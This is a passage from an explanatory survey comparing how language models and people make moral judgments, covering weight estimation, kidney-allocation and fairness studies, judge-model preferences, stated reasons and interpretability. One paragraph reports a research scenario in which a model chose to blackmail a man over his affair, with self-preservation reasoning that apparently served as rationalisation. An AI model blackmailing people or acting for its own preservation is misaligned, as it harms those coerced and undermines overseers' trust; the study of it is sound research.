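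A model may react to an edited story for reasons other than the moral detail being tested. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by matching pairs of stories with twin pairs. One pair concerns a parent who drives off without fastening a child's seatbelt. Its twin uses the same scenario, verb and edit, but only the driver is at risk. If a model reacts equally to both edits, it may be reacting to seatbelts rather than to the danger to someone else. Such twins are hard to write, and only 23 of the 35 passed the researchers' checks.

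The 72 variations by Dillion, Liu and colleagues read more naturally than the mosquito example, but they deliberately change both wording and meaning, so it is harder to trace a difference between people and models to one detail.

Researchers must also choose whether to show each person one version of a case or both. Schröder and colleagues showed each person only one, which keeps people from noticing the edit and exaggerating its importance. But this reveals only how the group's average moved, not whether a few people reversed their view or everyone softened theirs. Researchers could find out by showing both versions to the same people, days apart and among other cases.

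Finally, a model's training data may have included a published scenario, perhaps with people's ratings. The model could then match people on the original from memory and fail on the edited version, whatever criterion it normally uses. *How are those AI participants doing anyway* explains that the 2023 researchers checked for this by looking at how GPT completed the openings of scenarios, and concluded that it had not merely memorised them. The safest approach is to write both versions afresh and keep them private until the test is over. The 30 rewordings and their human ratings have been public since 2025, so a new model that gets the beard and briefcase cases right may have been trained on those ratings.

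## Measuring how much weight each consideration gets

Changing one detail of a case shows whether it affects the verdict, but hard moral choices usually involve several competing considerations. To measure how much each consideration counts, researchers vary several details at once, collect many choices, and estimate the weights that best explain them.

### From choices to weights

In the usual design, a judge chooses between two options, A and B, such as two patients who need the same kidney. For each attribute, let *d* be the difference between A and B. The *logistic model* multiplies each difference by a weight *w*, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

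score = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The constant *b* accounts for any tendency to choose whichever option comes first. A computer finds the values of *b* and the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose two judges both favour younger patients and lighter drinkers. Let each *d* be 1 if patient A is better on that attribute, −1 if A is worse, and 0 if the patients are equal. The "age judge" gives age a weight of 2 and drinking a weight of 1, the "drinking judge" does the reverse, and *b* is 0 for both. They choose A this often:

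| Patient A compared with patient B | Age judge | Drinking judge |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, drinks the same | 88% | 73% |
| Same age, drinks less | 73% | 88% |
| Younger and drinks less | 95% | 95% |
| Younger but drinks more | 73% | 27% |

Both judges usually choose A in the first three rows. They disagree only when the attributes conflict, because the age judge's score is then 2 − 1 = 1 and the drinking judge's is 1 − 2 = −1.

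We can recover the weights by working backwards from the choices. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds, so if the age judge chooses the younger patient 88% of the time when only age differs, the weight of age is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2.

### When the weights mislead

The size of a weight depends on how consistent the judge is. A judge with weights of 4 and 2 makes the same trade-off between age and drinking as one with weights of 2 and 1, but chooses more consistently. To compare a model with people, we should therefore use the ratios between weights, not the weights themselves.

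If a judge never wavers, no set of weights fits best, because doubling the weights always makes the observed choices more probable under the model. The software then returns enormous weights, or weights that depend on whatever penalty the researcher added to keep them small. Many language models are almost this consistent. For a judge who never wavers, the first three rows of the table would all read 100%, and we could learn about relative weight only from the conflicts. It helps to vary the attributes in small steps and find where the choice flips. If a judge prefers a 30-year-old drinker to an abstainer until the abstainer is younger than 45, the judge gives drinking about the same weight as a 15-year difference in age.

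Pooling people's judgments causes the opposite problem. If half of a group cares mainly about age and the other half mainly about drinking, a single model fitted to everyone will give the two attributes equal weight, even though nobody in the group weighs them equally.

Attributes that go together are hard to separate. If the younger patient always drinks less, we can estimate only the sum of the two weights from the choices. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, faced a milder version of this problem on a website where people submit data with a question, receive two anonymous analyses by AI agents, and vote for the better one. They fitted the logistic model to 2,038 votes from 779 users, first with one feature at a time and then with nine features together, controlling for which AI models produced the analyses. The table gives odds ratios, which are e^w. A value of 1.5 means the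 odds of winning rise by half when the difference in that feature grows by one standard deviation.

| Feature | On its own | With the other eight (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer running time | 1.83 | 1.59 (1.29–1.99) |
| More tables | 1.68 | 1.58 (1.34–1.91) |
| More figures | 1.51 | 1.68 (1.36–2.14) |
| More pages | 1.31 | 0.73 (0.45–1.14) |
| More words | 1.28 | 0.81 (0.52–1.26) |

Reports with more pages or words seem to get more votes. Once the other features are included, the effects of page count and word count can't be distinguished from zero, so users may have liked long reports for their tables and figures. Both intervals are wide because page and word counts usually rise together, so the votes contain little information about the effect of either one alone.

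Leaving out an attribute can distort the weights fitted to the others. If the researcher describes only age and drinking, a judge who cares about life expectancy may infer it from both, and the weights on age and drinking will reflect that inference.

People may also judge without adding up weighted considerations. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Ten used non-linear rules, such as thresholds that count a feature only beyond a certain level. Four changed an opinion during the interview.

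In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) found something similar in 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave it an overall rating from 0 to 10. An extra point on one criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other scores were 1 or 2, but by about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. A weighted sum would give the same increase in both cases.

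Kitch and Shah also prove that a linear fit can get the order of importance backwards when some combinations of scores are rare. To see how the sample could matter, suppose a reviewer's rating is the lower of the scores for soundness and contribution. A linear fit will give almost all the weight to contribution in a sample where nearly every paper is sound, and to soundness in a sample of original but careless papers.

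### Who should get the kidney

The clearest evidence that people and models can share preferences but weigh them differently comes from *Who Gets the Kidney?* by Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026). They described eight patients, who were either 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and were either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. An earlier study had asked 289 people which patient should get a kidney in each of the 28 possible pairs. Dickerson and colleagues asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, about each pair 30 times. They counted how often each patient won rather than fitting a logistic model.

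Judges who all prefer the younger, lighter-drinking and healthier patient can disagree on only nine of the 28 pairs. In 12 of the other pairs, the patients differ in one attribute, and in the remaining seven, one patient is better on every attribute that differs. Two such judges would therefore agree on at least 68% of the pairs, however differently they weighed the attributes.

All the models had the same top two and bottom two patients as people. Any judge who favors younger, healthier patients who drink less must put the young, healthy, light drinker first and the old, heavy drinker with a history of cancer last, so agreement on those two places doesn't show how much weight each attribute gets. Agreement on second and seventh place shows only that people and models gave the least weight to the same attribute, health.

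People and the models differed over the other two attributes. People usually put age before drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the light drinker. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, so for them age must outweigh drinking and health combined. People might choose the older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer. Two of the Gemini models ranked all eight patients in the same order as people did.

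These priorities may depend on how the questions are asked. In the main experiment, each model could see its earlier questions and answers. When Dickerson and colleagues asked each question in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to always choosing the younger patient. So these models combined the attributes differently from people in a particular setting, but the results don't show that they have one fixed set of weights.

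A separate set of 14 comparisons described patients by age, drinking and number of dependents, and nine varied only one of these. The models mostly sided with the human majority on age and drinking but not always on dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer dependents. That preference was fragile. Putting patient B first reversed five of Haiku's 14 choices, all between patients with different numbers of dependents.

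Dickerson and colleagues also used kidney comparisons from the study by Boerstler and colleagues. When one patient was better on every attribute, people and models nearly always chose that patient. On the controversial comparisons, most models often disagreed with the human majority. These models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, while people gave more weight to time on the waiting list and to obesity.

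### Refusing to choose

Across the 14 comparisons, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2–6% of the models' answers. This partly compares many people with a single model asked many times. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a deployed model would give everybody the same answer.

The results on indecision don't have this problem, because a decision to flip a coin is one judge's response to one case. When the researchers added that option, people chose it fairly evenly across the comparisons, while models hardly ever chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still much less than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

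In the logistic model, we could represent indecision as a band of scores around 0 within which the judge declines to choose. Choosing to flip a coin for a pair would then show that the weighted differences nearly cancel out, which a forced choice would hide.

Training the models on people's choices only partly helped. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on further decisions by the same people. When the only options were the two patients, accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. A simple decision tree fitted to the same data reached 78%. When a coin flip was also allowed, the trained models used it often, but mostly in the wrong cases. Over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they failed to flip in over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

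### When is a share fair?

Judges can also differ only in their threshold, which appears in the logistic model's constant, not in its weights. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference using stories in which four pirates divide ten items of treasure. In one story, the treasure is worth $236 to you and your share is worth $73, and you have to say whether that is acceptable.

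Your share is *proportional* because it is worth more than a quarter of the total, $59. The division is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's share. This is a stronger guarantee, since an envy-free division is always proportional. One weaker guarantee is that your share would reach a quarter of the total if you received one more item.

Han and colleagues asked models the same ten questions, in the same order, that each of 150 people answered. The models gave the same answer as the person 55–67% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest of the seven models in the main comparison, did so 61% of the time. Models and people agreed most when the share was very small or very large, which is also when people agreed most with one another.

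People and models ranked the guarantees in the same order, accepting envy-free divisions most often, then proportional ones, then the rest. But people accepted divisions that met only the weaker guarantees about half the time, while most models accepted them much less often and the advanced reasoning models almost never did.

Han and colleagues describe this as a higher threshold, but a higher threshold alone would lower acceptance of every kind of division, and most of the models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did. The models' answers also changed more abruptly from one guarantee to the next, which would happen if the models gave the guarantees more weight or if their answers were less noisy.

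Models and people may also differ in how much weight they give to what others receive. People accepted 80% of the shares that met a proportional or weaker guarantee when they saw only their own share, and 86% when they saw everyone's. With the same change in what it saw, GPT-5.6 Terra's acceptance rate fell from 33% to 19%. Seeing that another pirate had a better share seems to have made the model, but not people, less likely to accept a division.

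Another version of the task let participants swap shares. When a swap would benefit both pirates, all the models took it over 80% of the time, while people took it less than half the time. Many people also made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most of the models never did. Some of those swaps may have been mistakes, but if they were deliberate, people were giving weight to a consideration that most of the models ignored.

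### Whether models rank moral values at all

A weighted score puts all the options in a single order. If someone judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no set of weights can reproduce their choices, because those choices don't fit a single order. Choices without such a cycle are called *transitive*.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on short stories about seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, restricting someone's liberty, disloyalty, disrespect for authority, and violating something sacred. The models chose which act was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs. There were six sets of stories, and each pair appeared in both orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each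 answer directly from the model instead of estimating it by repeating the question.

| Test | Sets of choices that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the likelier answer to every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking predicts every answer, each with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| The probabilities could come from switching between several rankings | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in ten of its 12 sets and the second in six.

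The first result shows that the models' choices had a great deal of structure, even though it was often incomplete. If a judge made all 21 choices by coin flip, a single ranking would fit only about one set in 400 (7! / 2²¹). A set could also fail to fit a single ranking because of one near-tie that fell the wrong way.

The bigger problem is that the structure depended on the order of the two stories. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or where it broke down. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm worst of the seven wrongs when the stories were in their original order and second least bad when they were reversed.

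A bias toward the story in one position could produce much of this even in a model with a fixed ranking. Suppose a model scores disloyalty at 0, unfairness at 0.6 and physical harm at 1.2, and adds 0.8 to whichever story comes first. If disloyalty comes before unfairness, it wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If unfairness comes before physical harm, it wins by 1.4 to 1.2. But physical harm beats disloyalty by 1.2 to 0.8 even when disloyalty comes first, so the three choices form a cycle.

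When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier study put the same two at the extremes. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of that model's 12 sets, so they call it an artefact of averaging.

Averaging may partly explain the result. Averaging the two orders of a pair sensibly removes position bias, but averaging six different sets of stories can hide real differences between them. Averaging only the two orders within each set would show whether position bias or differences between the sets matter more. Human raters had also found the physical harms worse than the disloyal acts in every set, so a judge who looked only at severity could produce the same extremes.

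All five models answered without reasoning first, so the result doesn't show whether models that reason before answering have more consistent rankings. Wasson and colleagues also had to leave out Claude because its answer probabilities aren't available.

### What people and models prefer in AI responses

Researchers choose which attributes to include when they describe a kidney patient, but two AI responses can differ in too many ways to list. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, therefore used a program to find the attributes. They took 27,734 pairs of responses that people had already compared, excluding questions with an objectively correct answer, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose a response from each pair.

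The researchers converted each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its content, then subtracted one list from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that represents each input with only a few active features, learned 32 features from these differences. GPT-5.1 described each feature in words after seeing its five strongest examples. Another model checked each description against 100 more pairs, and 18 of the 32 passed.

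The models agreed with people on 68–70.5% of the pairs and with one another on about 82%. Wedgwood and colleagues then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, after allowing for length:

- All three models preferred responses about concrete structures and measurable processes to responses that embraced flexibility or uncertainty. People leaned the other way.
- Everyone tended to prefer responses that discussed emotions and empathy to ones about personal growth and resilience, but the models' preference was stronger by at least seven percentage points.
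- Fulfilling a harmful request instead of refusing it helped a response about six points less with Claude and GPT-5.1 than with people.

These differences are real but explain only part of the models' choices. Given one pair where the first response won and one where the second did, we can use the 32 features together to tell which is which only 61–66% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The weight measured for one feature may also partly reflect other features, because the regression controls for length but not for them.

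GPT-5.1 agreed with users only about 30% of the time on advice from two Reddit forums. Random guessing would give 50% agreement, so either the model's preferences were nearly opposite to the users' or some of the labels were reversed. The labels should be checked before anyone draws strong conclusions from the finding that GPT-5.1 disfavors legal advice to file lawsuits.

In *DSArena*, agreement was similar. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro each judged 500 pairs of data analyses and agreed with the user's vote 66–67% of the time. They differed in what they tended to choose:

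| Analysis with | Chosen by people | Chosen by models, average |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| More files | 64.9% | 71.7% |
| More uses of software tools | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% |

Each of these rates covers only one feature, so they have the problem we saw with pages and words. People may have chosen longer reports only because those had more figures. We could compare the weights more fairly by fitting the nine-feature model to the models' choices as well as people's.

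Sun and colleagues also looked at 37 pairs in which one analysis had better figures and the other was more correct. The models chose the more correct one 68–78% of the time, and people chose it 41% of the time. But the models had decided which analysis was more correct, so it isn't surprising that they favoured it. People may have disagreed with the models about correctness or failed to notice the errors, rather than caring less about them.

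### Seeing differently or weighing differently

Two judges can choose different responses because they disagree about which is clearer, or because they disagree about how much clarity matters. To distinguish these causes, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 models to make an overall choice between two responses and, separately, to judge which had more of each of 87 attributes. Across 50,013 pairs, the models agreed on 74% of overall choices and 88% of attribute judgments.

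In one example, 19 models split 11 to 8 over which of two answers about home workouts was better. All 19 rated the same answer as more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent judgment rated the other as more insightful. The models apparently differed in which quality they gave more weight.

Cao and colleagues then fitted the logistic model to each judge's choices. Weights estimated from two halves of the same judge's data were almost identical (a reliability of 0.91 or more), while the weights of different judges correlated at 0.61 on average. The judge models therefore had fairly stable priorities that differed from one another.

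But the judges' perceptions differed more on some of the attributes that mattered most. When two models preferred different responses, they agreed on which was more harmful 92% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64% of the time. Different weights therefore can't explain all of their disagreement, because part of it was about facts.

There is much less evidence about people. Seven people judged 23 cases, agreeing on 62% of overall choices and 92% of attribute judgments. The researchers chose the cases, mostly because models disagreed about them, and asked about only two or three attributes in each. The results fit the idea that people also share perceptions and differ in priorities, but the study is too small to show how common that is.

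Cao and colleagues also kept each model's attribute judgments and fitted new weights to the labels of 17 datasets, nine of which record human preferences. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, so the new weights removed about a sixth of the disagreement. The rest could come from noisy labels, different perceptions, missing attributes, or judges who don't simply add up weighted attributes.

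Kitch and Shah compared people with models more directly, using about 27,800 conference paper reviews each from human reviewers, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They estimated a rule for how each source turned its scores for soundness, presentation and contribution into an overall rating, assuming only that a higher score never lowers the rating. They then applied the human rule and each model's rule to the same scores and averaged the squared difference between the resulting ratings. This *preference misalignment* was 0.97 for GPT-4o and 5.16 for Llama.

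Taking square roots gives typical differences of about 1.0 and 2.3 points on a ten-point scale. Individual human reviewers differed from the shared human pattern by about 1.1 points, so GPT-4o was about as close to that pattern as a typical reviewer. Both models are old, and GPT-4o used only part of the range of criterion scores, so its estimate is less certain outside that range.

A model could combine the three scores exactly as people do and still recommend different papers, because it rates some papers as sound when people find errors in them. So preference misalignment doesn't measure how often a model and people agree about papers.

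## Comparing stated reasons and features inside the model

Asking judges for a reason takes only one more question, while estimating their weights takes many choices from each of them. Two studies have compared the reasons people give with those language models give. Other researchers have looked inside models for the parts that produce a moral verdict.

### Same verdict, different reason

Machidon and colleagues took their 500 questions from ETHICS, a collection of short moral cases, choosing 100 from each of its five parts. Three people from a pool of five and seven models answered each question. For three of the parts, the people and models also chose reasons from a fixed list. When they condemned an everyday act, they could pick any of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and showing respect. When they judged an excuse for not doing a duty (the *deontology* part), they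 picked one of four descriptions: impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong.

The three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority verdict on 88–89% of the questions, but their reasons differed more from people's. People most often called an excuse irrelevant (37.9% of their choices), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%), as did the four smaller open models (55.8%).

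In one question, a driver who should be paying cash at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant, since stealing a car doesn't affect how you pay a toll, but every model chose "morally wrong" as the reason.

The leading models matched the majority on 88–94% of the excuse questions, so different verdicts can't explain most of this gap. But more than one label can apply. The excuse is irrelevant and the theft is wrong, so a judge who may pick only one label has to choose between them. In another case, someone says they needn't walk the dog soon because they walked him yesterday. All three people called that excuse irrelevant, but several models chose "morally wrong". The explanation works less well here, because "morally wrong" seems a strong description of walking a dog late.

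The reasons given on the justice questions are less informative, because "deserved" and "not deserved" nearly restate the verdict. People chose "deserved" more often than "not deserved" (52.0% against 37.3%), while the leading models chose the two about equally often (44.0% against 46.0%). This difference may only mean that the models rejected more claims. For example, a seller says he deserves good publicity from a customer because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable, but the leading models did not.

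### People also give different reasons

Before concluding that models have different grounds, we need to know how far people's reasons overlap with one another's:

| Reasons compared | Two people | Two leading models | Two open models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday acts | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
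| Description of the excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Reason about justice | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

The first two rows show overlap, which is the number of principles both judges chose divided by the number that either chose. If one judge picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and honesty, the overlap is 1/3. The other rows show the share of cases in which both judges picked the same reason.

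In every row, the overlap between a model and a person is 83–89% of the overlap between two people. Most of the variety in reasons is therefore also found among people, and the paper's phrase "systematic divergence" makes the gap sound larger than it is.

Noise probably doesn't explain all of the remaining gap on everyday acts. Models agreed with one another more than people did, so they weren't choosing principles at random. If they had shared people's priorities and only been more consistent, we would expect a model to agree with a person at least as often as another person does. The leading models mentioned respect more than people did (25.7% of mentions against 18.4%) and harm less (34.7% against 41.3%), while people mentioned promises and truthfulness more. In the last two rows, the open models agreed with one another less than people did. Because the final column pools all seven models,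 the open models' inconsistency may explain some of the gap in those rows.

A model's rate of agreement with people's verdicts was a poor guide to how closely its reasons matched theirs. Claude and Gemini matched the majority verdict almost equally often, but Gemini's mix of reasons differed from people's considerably more than Claude's did.

The leading models' response kappas look much better than these overlaps, but we inferred earlier that pooling questions with different answer labels inflates them. Two further calculations support this inference without proving it. First, the kappa among the three leading models implies a chance agreement of 0.52 on the same questions, so the 0.22 implied by their kappas with the majority can't come from how those models answered. Second, if every pair of labels were evenly balanced, pooling would give a chance agreement of 0.10 if each of the five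 kinds of question had its own pair, and 0.22 if three kinds shared one. At least two kinds share a pair, since excuses and justice claims are both labelled "reasonable" or "unreasonable".

### A narrower set of values

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compares reasons in people's own words. It uses 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each dilemma has about 32 comments that give a verdict and a reason. The researchers reworded the posts and kept only those that a model no longer recognised as coming from the forum. They asked each model for as many verdicts on a dilemma as there were comments, and compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the model with the share from the commenters.

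The best single models differed from people by about 25 percentage points on average, and a panel of ten models differed by 22. On the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, the differences rose to about 34 points for the single models and about 30 for the panel.

This rise doesn't show that the models used a different criterion, because a judge can think like one member of a group without matching how the group's verdicts are split. Someone who always gives the same verdict is 50 percentage points away from an evenly split group, but only 5 away from a group in which 95% agree with them.

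The comparison of values has a similar problem. Another language model extracted the values from each reason, and the researchers sorted them into 60 kinds. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their value mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. Nine values appear on both lists. Autonomy, the most common value on both, accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

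But the human reasons came from many different people, while the models' came from asking the same systems repeatedly. Thirty-two people will probably mention more values than one person would in 32 attempts. We would need to follow individual commenters across many dilemmas to find out whether a typical person draws on a wider range of values than a model does.

The gap is also smaller within a single dilemma. On a scale where 1 means every value is equally common, average diversity was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. If the scale is relative to all 60 values, these scores are equivalent to about ten equally common values for people and between six and seven for models.

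### Whether the reasons produced the verdict

The main objection to both studies is that a stated reason may have had nothing to do with the verdict. The standard prompt in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* asked for the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes its answer in order, so the written explanation could not have influenced the verdict, although the same internal considerations might have shaped both.

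A model's stated reasons may not drive its decision even when it writes them first. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied a scenario in which a model could blackmail a man whose affair it had discovered. The researchers inserted sentences into the model's reasoning and measured how often it then chose blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect, which suggests they were rationalisations when the model wrote them itself. Sentences that identified the affair as leverage, or planned what to do, had a larger effect.

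Kasat, Singh and colleagues looked for mismatches between models' reasons and choices in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026). They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Language models classified more than 600 responses that 13 models gave to six dilemmas. They put 86% of the responses in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for typical adults. Some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that seemed to fit a lower stage.

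This is weak evidence that the reasons were false. Kohlberg's stages describe how someone reasons, and two people at the same stage can make opposite choices, so it is unclear what stage a choice alone belongs to. Reasons and choices were also fairly strongly associated overall (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). Even if a model's reasons and choices matched perfectly, it could have made up the reasons afterwards.

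Testing what a model's explanation predicts is more informative. A researcher can ask the model to edit a case just enough to reverse its own verdict, then give it the edited case in a new conversation. If the verdict doesn't change, the model was wrong about where its decision boundary lies. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) uses this test and finds such explanations unreliable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models do better, and that their edits increasingly target the evidence people would point to.

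The same study found that a prompt built around rationales made the edits smaller and more like people's explanations, but less likely to reverse the model's verdict. So a model's reasons can overlap more with people's while becoming a worse guide to what the model does, which is a serious problem for any comparison that scores models on how human their reasons look.

### Reporting one's own weights

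Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report the weights behind their choices. They invented 100 characters who each chose between two options, such as two apartments or two refrigerators. Each character had random weights on five attributes. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily each attribute counted.

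The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not been trained on the characters' choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like can't explain the result. When Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the weights correctly for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75.

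Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, gave people the same kind of task. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then said how much each attribute had counted. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were only slightly lower without them. Participants also reported their weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, so they weren't just inferring the weights from what they had chosen.

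These correlations are on the high side. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, earlier studies typically found 0.40 to 0.70. We can't conclude that people know themselves better than models do, because the models had to keep 100 characters' preferences apart while each person reported only their own. None of these were moral choices, either.

We have reason to expect people to do worse on moral questions. *Just wrong?* discusses moral dumbfounding, in which people stick to a moral verdict but can't give a reason for it. *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* describes experiments on choice blindness, in which researchers secretly switch a person's answer. Some people don't notice and give reasons for the opposite of what they chose.

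But people's reasons sometimes influence their judgments. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, asking people to think about their reasons changed how they judged moral dilemmas. Asking for reasons may therefore change the criterion that a researcher is trying to measure.

### What comparing reasons is good for

Machidon and colleagues accept most of this objection. They treat the reasons as "expressed moral grounds" and say that these are not evidence of what caused a model's verdict. They think the reasons still matter because people can inspect and dispute them, and because they affect how a system explains its decisions to users.

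This reply is fair and has some practical support. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted a model's answers to altered questions more accurately after reading its explanations. An explanation can therefore be informative even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. But the reply also means that the study under discussion shows only that models and people explain the same verdict differently, not whether they reached it on different grounds.

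We could connect the two by combining reasons with the edits discussed earlier. Suppose the driver at the toll booth says, "No because I bought this car." The excuse is as irrelevant as before, but there is no longer a theft. If the theft mattered to the models, they should now be less sure that the excuse is unreasonable. If they rejected the excuse because it was irrelevant and chose "morally wrong" only as a label, the edit should make little difference.

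### Parts of a model that produce moral verdicts

With a language model, researchers can also change the internal computation and see how the verdict changes. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* did this for 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. It focused on *attention heads*, components that bring in information from earlier words.

To measure a head's effect, the researchers ran a model on a phrase such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". They then replaced the head's output with its output for "Comforting a crying child" and measured how far the model's prediction for the next word shifted from "wrong" towards "right". In each model they picked the ten heads that stood out most on moral phrases.

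Such heads could respond to at least three things: moral content, any judgment of conduct by a norm, or just the word "morally". The researchers therefore wrote new pairs of phrases, some moral and some about other norms, such as verifying a surprising statistic before citing it versus trusting it. They showed each pair with and without "morally". Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed.

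| What the ten heads respond to | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Moral content | A larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on other norms |
| Any norm | Equal shares, with or without "morally" |
| The word "morally" | Little effect once the word is gone |

With the word "morally", the heads' share of the total effect was the same on moral pairs as on other norms (a ratio of 1.00). Without it, the ratio was 0.90, and the heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads. This fits the second row best, but "any norm" may still be too narrow, because the heads seem to be part of a general mechanism for telling good from bad. Without "morally", they were equally involved in distinguishing winning a raffle from losing one, where there is no conduct to judge.

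With "morally" in the prompt, replacing the ten heads' outputs with their averages removed a median of 23% of the models' preference for the better version of a moral pair and 28% for other norms. On 400 sentences from ETHICS, it removed 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads. But when the models had to choose between two options, replacing these heads had a larger effect than replacing any of the random sets in only six or seven of the 14 models. Most comparisons with people use a choice or a label, so we can't assume that the same heads produce those verdicts.

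The researchers also examined features from sparse autoencoders, the method that found attributes of AI responses in the previous section. Many features that had seemed to respond to moral content were mainly responding to the word "morally". They were almost as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a phrase about an actual wrong. Someone who tested them only on moral prompts could easily have mistaken them for part of the model's criterion.

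The models could still tell moral matters from other ones. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", they favoured the same standard as the human raters 81–92% of the time. The researchers also removed or altered the internal pattern for moral words in eight models. In seven of them, this weakened moral preferences by 2–11% and other preferences less or not at all. So information about whether a matter is moral has a small effect on the verdict.

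None of this settles whether a model uses the same considerations as people. Two judges could both have a general mechanism for evaluating good and bad, but one might respond to harm and the other to rule-breaking. To compare their considerations, we would have to find out what each mechanism responds to.

### When moral content affects other judgments

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found that moral content affected models' grammar ratings but not people's. They took 17 acts, from very good to very bad, and wrote four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical mistakes. The correlation between ratings of how moral and how grammatical the sentences were was 0.05 for people, 0.39 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. A smaller Qwen model rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77 on a scale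 from −10 to 10, although the sentence has no grammatical mistakes.

The effect went mainly in one direction. These models' moral ratings hardly depended on grammar and had a correlation of about 0.98 with people's, so a test of moral judgment alone would have shown nothing unusual. The effect on grammar isn't a general property of language models, because the closed models did not show it.

Moral content also affected ratings of economic value, including those of GPT-5.4 nano. These sentences included a cheap or expensive object in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist during a kidney donation. This result is harder to interpret because Cho and colleagues compared the models' ratings with retail prices, not with people's ratings. A model might also take the question to be about the value of the whole event.

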